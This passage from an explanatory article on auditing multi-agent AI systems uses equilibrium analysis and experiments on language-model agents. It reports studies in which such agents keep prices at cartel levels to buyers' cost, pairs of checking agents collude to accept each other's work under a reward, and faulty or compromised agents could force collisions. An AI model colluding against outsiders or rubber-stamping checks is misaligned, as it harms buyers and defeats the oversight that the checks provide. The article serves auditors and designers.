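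Kang tested copies of Qwen 3.5-27B against each other in five repeated games, with 20 runs for each combination of game and procedure. Every run lasted at least 200 rounds, and the scores come from rounds 190 to 200. In one procedure, the model chose an action with its reasoning switched off. In another, it predicted the opponent's next action before choosing its own. In the planning procedure, the model guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and a program then simulated possible responses and picked the best.

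| Procedure | Matches any recognised equilibrium | Matches the cooperative target | Matches the target with unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Guess the strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

For the prisoner's dilemma, the second column of the table counts both mutual defection and mutual cooperation as success, so two agents can score 100% with either. For the cooperative target, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told each agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Even with this help, the two simpler procedures never reached the target when the payoffs were known. The planning procedure nearly always did, which supports Kang's claim that agents need to plan ahead to sustain cooperation. But in that procedure a program calculated the response,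 and the prompt had already specified the equilibrium. The same model reached different equilibria when the software around it changed, so an auditor has to test the complete agent and not only the language model inside it.

### Mixed groups and model updates

Most of these experiments pair a model with itself, but agents from different companies will often run on different models. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, the share of welfare-optimal choices was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss. Two models that each coordinate well with their own copies may follow different conventions, so the auditor has to test the actual pairings.

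The mix can also change as companies switch to whichever model earns the most. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) simulates this for a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group risks a large loss if its members don't contribute enough to reach a shared target. When all the agents played in one group, copying the most successful model favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed the least. At a 0.9 risk of loss, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. From seven or eight agents upwards, at moderate and high risk, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose copies achieve the best total payoff together. According to the paper, imitation doesn't necessarily favour a model whose play is optimal or a Nash equilibrium. An audit of today's agents may therefore not apply to the mix that competition later produces.

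Updates to a single company's models can change behaviour just as much. Affonso found that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Coordination varied much less, with rates between 0.62 and 0.85 across all 25 models. The headline comparison between GPT-5 Nano (1.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (71.5%) is less reliable than these trends. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine models that played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination, whereas GPT-5 Nano also played against other language models. Different opponents may account for part of the gap.

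Newer models therefore show no steady trend toward or away from equilibrium play. Cobben and colleagues likewise found no consistent relation between a model's general capability and the welfare it achieves. An auditor should repeat the behavioural tests after every model update, even if the game model hasn't changed.

### Building the selection rule into the agents

A designer can try to choose the equilibrium in advance. Cobben and colleagues told six models that a trusted mediator would privately recommend an action to each player, as in a correlated equilibrium. The share of welfare-optimal choices rose from 0.62 to about 0.93. Almost a third of the scenarios are prisoner's dilemmas, so the models must have cooperated in most of those, even though no recommendation can make cooperation an equilibrium in that game. They apparently followed recommendations against their own interests, which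 a correlated equilibrium does not assume players will do.

Other methods sometimes made outcomes worse. In the game of chicken, each driver wants to go straight while the other swerves, and they crash if neither swerves. Letting the models exchange messages raised the crash rate from 6% to 26%, and letting them sign contracts raised it to 38%. Models often went straight when told that the other driver would swerve.

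In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build a selection rule into the agents' objectives. They argue that teams of language models are unstable because several ways of working together are each consistent. If one agent divides up the task while another expects a debate, the team fails, even though either method would work if both used it. They also prove that agents can keep losing value while playing an equilibrium in every round. If one equilibrium is worth Δ less than another, and the agents play the worse one with probability at least p in every round of learning, the expected loss over T rounds is at least pΔT.

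One remedy gives each agent a bonus for randomising, with its own weight α. The agent then chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's expected payoff, so its choices are nearly deterministic when α is small and nearly random when α is large. If the smallest α among the agents exceeds a measure of how strongly their payoffs depend on one another's behaviour, there is exactly one equilibrium, and under further conditions a standard learning method converges to it.

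Having a single equilibrium makes the agents easier to predict, but it doesn't make the equilibrium a good one. Suppose both agents in the shared-tool game get the bonus in the first step with α = 0.2, and any unfinished agent always uses the tool in the last. An agent whose partner uses the tool with probability y expects to gain 0.64 − 0.84y by using it instead of waiting, so both agents' behaviour is consistent when

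y = 1/(1 + exp(−(0.64 − 0.84y)/0.2)), which gives y ≈ 0.63.

This is the only equilibrium at that value of α, and the agents collide in it with probability 0.63. The bonus has removed the two equilibria in which one agent goes first and the agents collide with probability only 0.2.

Xie and colleagues use two versions of their method. One adjusts the models' prompts without changing the models, and it improved results on six reasoning and planning benchmarks by an average of 4.3 percentage points over comparable methods. The other trains the models further and improved results by 8.5 points. The teams in these tests worked on a shared task, so the results provide little evidence about agents whose owners want different things. The researchers acknowledge that their condition for a unique equilibrium can be too strict for systems of language models, and they treat it mainly as a design principle.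 An auditor of a system that uses this method would still have to measure how the trained agents behave.

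## What an equilibrium guarantee says about safety

Suppose PRISM-games reports an equilibrium of the shared-tool game in which agent 1 goes first and the agents collide with probability 0.2. The server's owner set a limit of 0.25 and would like to conclude that the agents are safe. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. The model has the right states, actions and probabilities.
2. The payoffs in the model are the ones the agents actually pursue.
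3. The agents play the equilibrium that the tool returned.
4. No group of agents departs from it together.
5. No agent is faulty or under an attacker's control.
6. The outcome is acceptable for people outside the game.

The model checker shows only that, in the model, neither agent gains by changing its own strategy. The six premises need separate evidence.

### Evidence about the agents

The best evidence for the model is a successful prediction. An auditor can estimate the probabilities from some of the logs, then predict the collision rate in fresh runs, including runs in which a script makes one agent depart from its usual behaviour. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, force such departures in simulated markets. They copy a running market, make one seller cut its price for one period in the copy, and compare the rival's later prices in the two versions. Both versions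 use the same random seeds so that they differ only because of the cut. This works best with models that the auditor hosts. When Tran and Yu copied markets without forcing a cut, the answers in the copy matched the original in 94–98% of calls on their own servers, but in only 23–45% of calls through OpenAI's interface.

The auditor can test the assumed payoffs by changing something that should not matter to an agent that has them. Multiplying every price and cost by ten, as if the currency had changed, leaves the equilibria of a pricing game the same once prices are converted back. Tran and Yu tried this on six open-weight models, running one both with and without reasoning, and the prices shifted in six of the seven cases. Qwen3-8B went from far above the monopoly price to just below it. It was reacting to the size of the numbers, so a model that assumes it maximises profit would mispredict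 its behaviour.

Agents can also keep acting as if an old payoff still applied. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a task in which each checked the other's work against a rule that was impossible to satisfy, while a reward favoured acceptance. Pairs that had learned to accept each other's work kept doing so after being told that the reward had stopped, and a payoff penalty had no significant effect. Wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion in every case. A game model of these agents would therefore need to include their memories in its states, and the current reward would be a poor guide to their payoffs.

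Whether agents play the equilibrium in the query depends on the model, the prompt and the partner, so the auditor has to test the deployed agents together. A designer who installs both strategies and stops the agents from changing them has less to test. Checking every equilibrium removes the need to know which one the agents play, but the guarantee still applies only if they play one.

Ruling out joint departures takes more work, because n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 26 groups for five agents and over a million for twenty. The shared-tool game has only one such group, and both of its agents can gain by departing together. If agent 1 goes first and fails, the two agents could toss a coin for the last step instead of both using the tool. Their chances of finishing would rise from 0.84 and 0.68 to 0.88 and 0.72, and they would never collide. This joint departure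 makes the system safer, but a joint departure by competing sellers could create a cartel.

To account for faulty or compromised agents, the auditor can let one agent at a time act in any way and compute the most harm it could do while the others keep to the plan. This takes no more computation than measuring a deviation gain. When agent 1 goes first, agent 2 can raise the collision probability from 0.2 to 1 by using the tool immediately. Doing so would lower its own chance of finishing from 0.68 to 0.48, which deters an agent whose goal is to finish its job but not one that an attacker controls.

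### When a stable outcome harms outsiders

Nothing in the definition of an equilibrium refers to anyone who isn't a player. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a market that shows why this matters. Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller i sells

qᵢ = 100 · exp((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

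units and earns (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ. In the equilibrium of a single round, both charge about 1.47. A monopolist who owned both companies would charge 1.92. If the sellers can choose only between these two prices, their profits are:

| | Seller 2: low price | Seller 2: high price |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1: low price** | 22.3, 22.3 | 36.8, 11.8 |
| **Seller 1: high price** | 11.8, 36.8 | 33.7, 33.7 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more at the low price whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both charged the high price. Under the standard measure for this demand formula, buyers gain 71.5 per round when both prices are low and 32.7 when both are high. If both sellers move from the low price to the high one, they earn a combined 22.9 more per round, while buyers lose 38.8.

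If the sellers meet again and again, the high price can become stable. Suppose each charges it until the other undercuts, and the low price forever after. A seller who undercuts gains 3.1 once and loses 11.5 in every later round. If a profit one round later is worth d times as much as a profit now, undercutting doesn't pay when

3.1 ≤ 11.5 · d/(1 − d), which means that d is at least about 0.21.

If the sellers can choose any price, the most profitable cut is to about 1.66, and d has to be at least 0.39. Either way, patient sellers have an equilibrium at the monopoly price. Since no pair of prices earns them more, that equilibrium is also welfare-optimal, where "welfare" means the welfare of the players, in this case the sellers in the cartel.

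As the earlier example with punishments showed, PRISM-games can miss equilibria that rest on threats over several rounds. It can handle a simpler version, in which each company chooses a pricing program once and runs it for ten rounds. One program always charges the low price. The other charges the high price until its rival charges the low one, and the low price from then on. The third number in each cell is the buyers' gain:

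| | Company 2: always low | Company 2: high until undercut |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: always low** | 223, 223, 715 | 237, 212, 703 |
| **Company 1: high until undercut** | 212, 237, 703 | 337, 337, 327 |

Both companies choosing "always low" is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing "high until undercut". There is also a randomised equilibrium, in which each company picks "high until undercut" about 10% of the time. The audit's conclusion depends on how the auditor includes the buyers.

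If the buyers are left out, a welfare-optimal query returns the high-price pair with a total of 675, and the auditor sees no sign of a problem. If the auditor then adds the buyers as a third player who has no actions and whose payoff is their gain, the equilibria stay the same, but the totals become 1,161 for the low-price pair and 1,002 for the high-price pair, so the query returns low prices. This answer is more dangerous because it looks reassuring, although the companies have the same reasons to collude as before.

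The third option is to state a separate property, for example that buyers gain at least 600 over the ten rounds, and check it in every equilibrium. The high-price pair is an equilibrium that violates this property, so the check lets the auditor find the cartel. Including outsiders' payoffs in the sum is useful to a designer who will choose the programs, but an auditor who has to predict what the companies will choose needs the separate property.

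The same table shows how large a fine has to be to remove the collusive equilibrium. Against a rival that charges the high price until undercut, a company earns 100 more by doing the same than by always charging the low price, so the expected fine for running that program has to be above 100. If the regulator catches a quarter of offenders, the fine itself has to be above 400.

### Experiments with pricing agents

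In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that this kind of collusion can emerge without anyone intending it. They used two Q-learning programs, which learn the value of each action by trial and error, to set prices in the market described above. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, punish a price cut and then return to high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites field evidence from a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software but not when only one did.

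Q-learners need very long training, which made some researchers doubt that companies would use them. Fish and colleagues therefore tried language models, which need none. Each seller's agent saw the prices, its own sales and its own profit for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could not communicate. With GPT-4, the researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods for each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt said that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the other, which sometimes produced prices above the monopoly level. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19, about halfway between the competitive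 profit of 22.29 and the monopoly profit of 33.75.

The reason for the high prices is harder to establish. Fish and colleagues reset their runs to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup, so worry about price wars explains part of the behaviour. They also found that sellers tended to follow each other's price changes, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu found the same statistical pattern in an agent that was instructed to care only about the current period and so had no reason to punish anyone.

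Tran and Yu's forced price cuts give more direct evidence. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, separately against two scripted rivals. One copied the model's last price, and the other kept undercutting the monopoly price unless a price war deterred it. They then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an outside observer could not have told them apart. When the agents had trained against the copying rival, a forced 10% price cut brought no response, and the seller who made it gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. When they had trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut in full, and the seller who made it lost 0.18.

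Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced a pair that enforced its high prices in this way, and even those pairs were not at an equilibrium, because price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. A check limited to exact equilibria would have missed both the pairs that enforced their prices and the pairs that did not, although buyers paid the cartel price in each case. To assess harm to outsiders, an auditor therefore has to measure what the agents do as well as analyse what would be stable. The enforcement test is still useful because its result affects the choice of remedy. Where no seller punishes price cuts, one that learns to undercut could break up the high prices by itself.

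Lee's experiment has four sellers, which makes collusion harder. At the monopoly price, each earns 0.20 per period. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 and reduces the others' earnings to 0.08 each. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning off or at its minimum. Each market had one model for all four sellers, two models with two sellers each, or all four models. Lee ran each of these 11 line-ups 20 times for 200 periods. In the single-model markets, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none of it because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and never settled, so their customers were no better off than under a profitable cartel.

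Mixing the models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and markets that included Claude were less collusive. Gemini earned less than its Claude and DeepSeek rivals, which priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

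*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about competition. It reports price increases of 22% with two patient language-model agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Language-model agents did not reach sustained collusion with Q-learners within 1,000 periods. This does not contradict Lee, because a language model differs more from a Q-learner than two companies' language models differ from each other. The two papers suggest that a regulator should not count on a variety of vendors to keep prices down.

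The experiments also give conflicting results about patience. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, agents told to care less about the future priced more competitively, as theory predicts. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profits were preferable to later ones, the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, although the agents wrote about price wars more often. An auditor who lowers the weight on future profits in a game model should check that the real agents respond to the same change.

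Companies may strengthen collusion without noticing. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that rewriting prompts to raise profits made the agents' prices steadier and improved their coordination, and that the effect carried over to markets the agents had not seen. The problem also extends beyond prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to produce and ended up dividing the market between them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who follow price trends.

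### Worst-case analysis

An auditor who doubts the agents' payoffs can use worst-case analysis instead, which assumes nothing about the other agents' goals, choice of equilibrium, agreements or faults. It still needs a correct model, and someone has to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

In the shared-tool game, suppose agent 1 wants the best guarantee of finishing its own job. The worst thing agent 2 can do in the last step is to use the tool, which it would do at equilibrium anyway, so the first-step payoffs stay the same. If agent 1 uses the tool in the first step with probability x, it finishes with probability

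- 0.48x + 0.68(1 − x) if agent 2 uses the tool,
- 0.84x + 0.20(1 − x) if agent 2 waits.

The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at x = 4/7, and agent 1 then finishes with probability 0.566 whatever agent 2 does. At the equilibria without randomisation, agent 1 would finish with probability 0.84 or 0.68, depending on who goes first. The guaranteed probability is lower because it requires no assumptions about agent 2.

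The randomised equilibrium also gives each agent a 0.566 chance of finishing, but doesn't guarantee it. An agent playing its part of that equilibrium uses the tool with probability 16/21, and its chance of finishing drops to 0.528 if the other agent always uses the tool. Playing for a guarantee can still put the server at risk. If both agents use the tool with probability 4/7 in the first step, and any agent that hasn't finished always uses it in the last step, they collide with probability 0.61.

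For the server's owner, worst-case analysis has another advantage. The equilibrium operator accepts only the players' own goals, but a worst-case query can ask about the collision itself:

`<<p1>>Pmin=? [F<=2 collided]`

The lowest collision probability that agent 1 can guarantee is zero, which it can achieve by using the tool only after agent 2 has finished. If agent 2 uses the tool whenever it can, agent 2 finishes with probability 0.96 and agent 1 with probability 0.64. The sum, 1.60, is higher than in any equilibrium. Agent 1 could raise its own chance to 0.68 by competing for the tool in the last step, so the owner has to install the strategy and keep agent 1 from changing it. Under this strategy, agent 1 never finishes if agent 2 never does.

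This guarantee is much stronger than a low collision probability at an equilibrium, because it holds even if agent 2 is malicious. Where a strategy, a lock or a permission can provide such a guarantee, it should be the first choice, especially when harm would be irreversible or the agents' owners are unknown. Equilibrium analysis is more useful when no such guarantee exists and there is good evidence of what the agents want. In the pricing game, a worst-case analysis of the buyers' position would assume that both sellers set the most harmful price available, so its result would have little bearing on real companies. In case studies where agents could gain by working together, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also found that equilibrium strategies performed better than worst-case ones. A designer with good reason to trust the agents' goals would lose that benefit by planning for the worst case.

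### Designing the incentives

Some researchers see equilibrium analysis mainly as a way to build safer systems. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, argue that training individual models cannot ensure safety, because agents that each look aligned can drift into collusion that tests of single agents do not reveal. They propose a "governance graph", which sets out what each agent may do, what monitors can observe, and which rewards and sanctions follow. They aim to make following the rules every agent's best response.

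A small calculation shows the idea. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, consider an agent that gains V if a false report gets through and loses L if an audit detects it. If honest and false reports cost the same to write, lying doesn't pay when

p · (V + L) ≥ V,

where p is the probability of detection. With V = 10 and L = 30, detecting a quarter of false reports is enough. In their experiment, a trading agent submitted proposals to a risk manager, both running on GPT-4.1. Few bad proposals got through at any level of auditing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

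Incentives work only on agents that respond to them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that capable models can develop goals that their developers neither chose nor know about. A designer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't calculate how large a sanction has to be. Blocking a harmful action avoids this problem. The evidence so far is mixed. Lee describes a test by some of the same researchers in which an external enforcement mechanism reduced collusion between producers run by language models, whereas forbidding it in the prompt did not. In Cahyono's experiment, penalties had no significant effect on pairs that were already colluding, but repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible ended the collusion at once.

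Equilibrium-based alignment applies the same approach to what models say. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) models social media accounts that are run by language models and choose which groups of people to speak for. An account gains from reaching a large group and loses from inconsistency and from resembling other accounts. At some equilibria, every account ignores the same group. A simplified example has two accounts, two groups with 90% and 10% of users, and no consistency term. If A is the weight on audience size and D the weight on being different, an account whose rival speaks for the large group gets 0.9A − D by also speaking for it and 0.1A by speaking for the small group. Neither account therefore speaks for the small group when D is below 0.8A, and a platform could change that by rewarding difference more. The calculation is reliable only if the accounts do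 value these things.

Another option is to train agents to avoid harming outsiders. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) point out that a cartel can be a Nash equilibrium. They subtract separate penalties from an agent's reward for being exploitable, colluding and harming others. Their method improved safety scores over the untrained model in four of five games. They also found that a penalty can have no effect, because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same task and a penalty that is equal for all of them cancels out. An auditor who copies the designer's reward formula into a game model could therefore include a penalty that never affected what the agent learned.

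### What the checks can detect

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divide failures among AI agents into three types, according to the agents' goals and what people want from the system:

| Failure | Definition | What an equilibrium check can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Equilibria that are bad for all of them | Clashes between agents that each follow a different equilibrium |
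| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Traps such as the prisoner's dilemma, and credible threats | Conflicts caused by private information or by actions missing from the model |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Stable arrangements that harm outsiders, if the model includes the outsiders and the agents' possible threats | High prices that are not an equilibrium, and secret signals in ordinary messages |

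A payoff table does not show whether a game is a conflict or healthy competition. Two agents that share a pool of credits can face the same prisoner's dilemma as two sellers in a market, but the pool's owner wants both agents to hold back, while the buyers want both sellers to undercut. Somebody has to judge from outside the game which outcome is desirable, and the auditor should write that judgement down as a property before running the tool.

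Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, be unable to make credible commitments, or destabilise one another as they adapt. A small change can spread through a network of agents, and competition can favour agents with harmful tendencies. A group can also develop goals or abilities that its members lack, and it creates new opportunities for attackers. Equilibrium analysis suits questions of commitment because it shows which promises and threats an agent would carry out. It handles feedback loops between adapting agents poorly, because an equilibrium is a point where adaptation could stop, and the damage may happen before the agents reach it, if they ever do.

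### A model audit statement

For the shared-tool game, a statement to the server's owner could read:

> This audit covers a model in which two agents share a build server for two steps and each tries only to maximise its own chance of finishing. If the model's probabilities and payoffs are exact, the chance of a collision is between 20% and 71% across its subgame-perfect Nash and correlated equilibria. Some equilibria therefore exceed the owner's limit of 25%, but those where one agent always goes first meet it. The auditor has not tested whether the deployed agents would keep to such a plan, and one faulty or compromised agent could make a collision certain. The audit did not examine agreements between the agents or any harm other than collisions. Any change to the models, prompts, tools or deadline requires a new audit.
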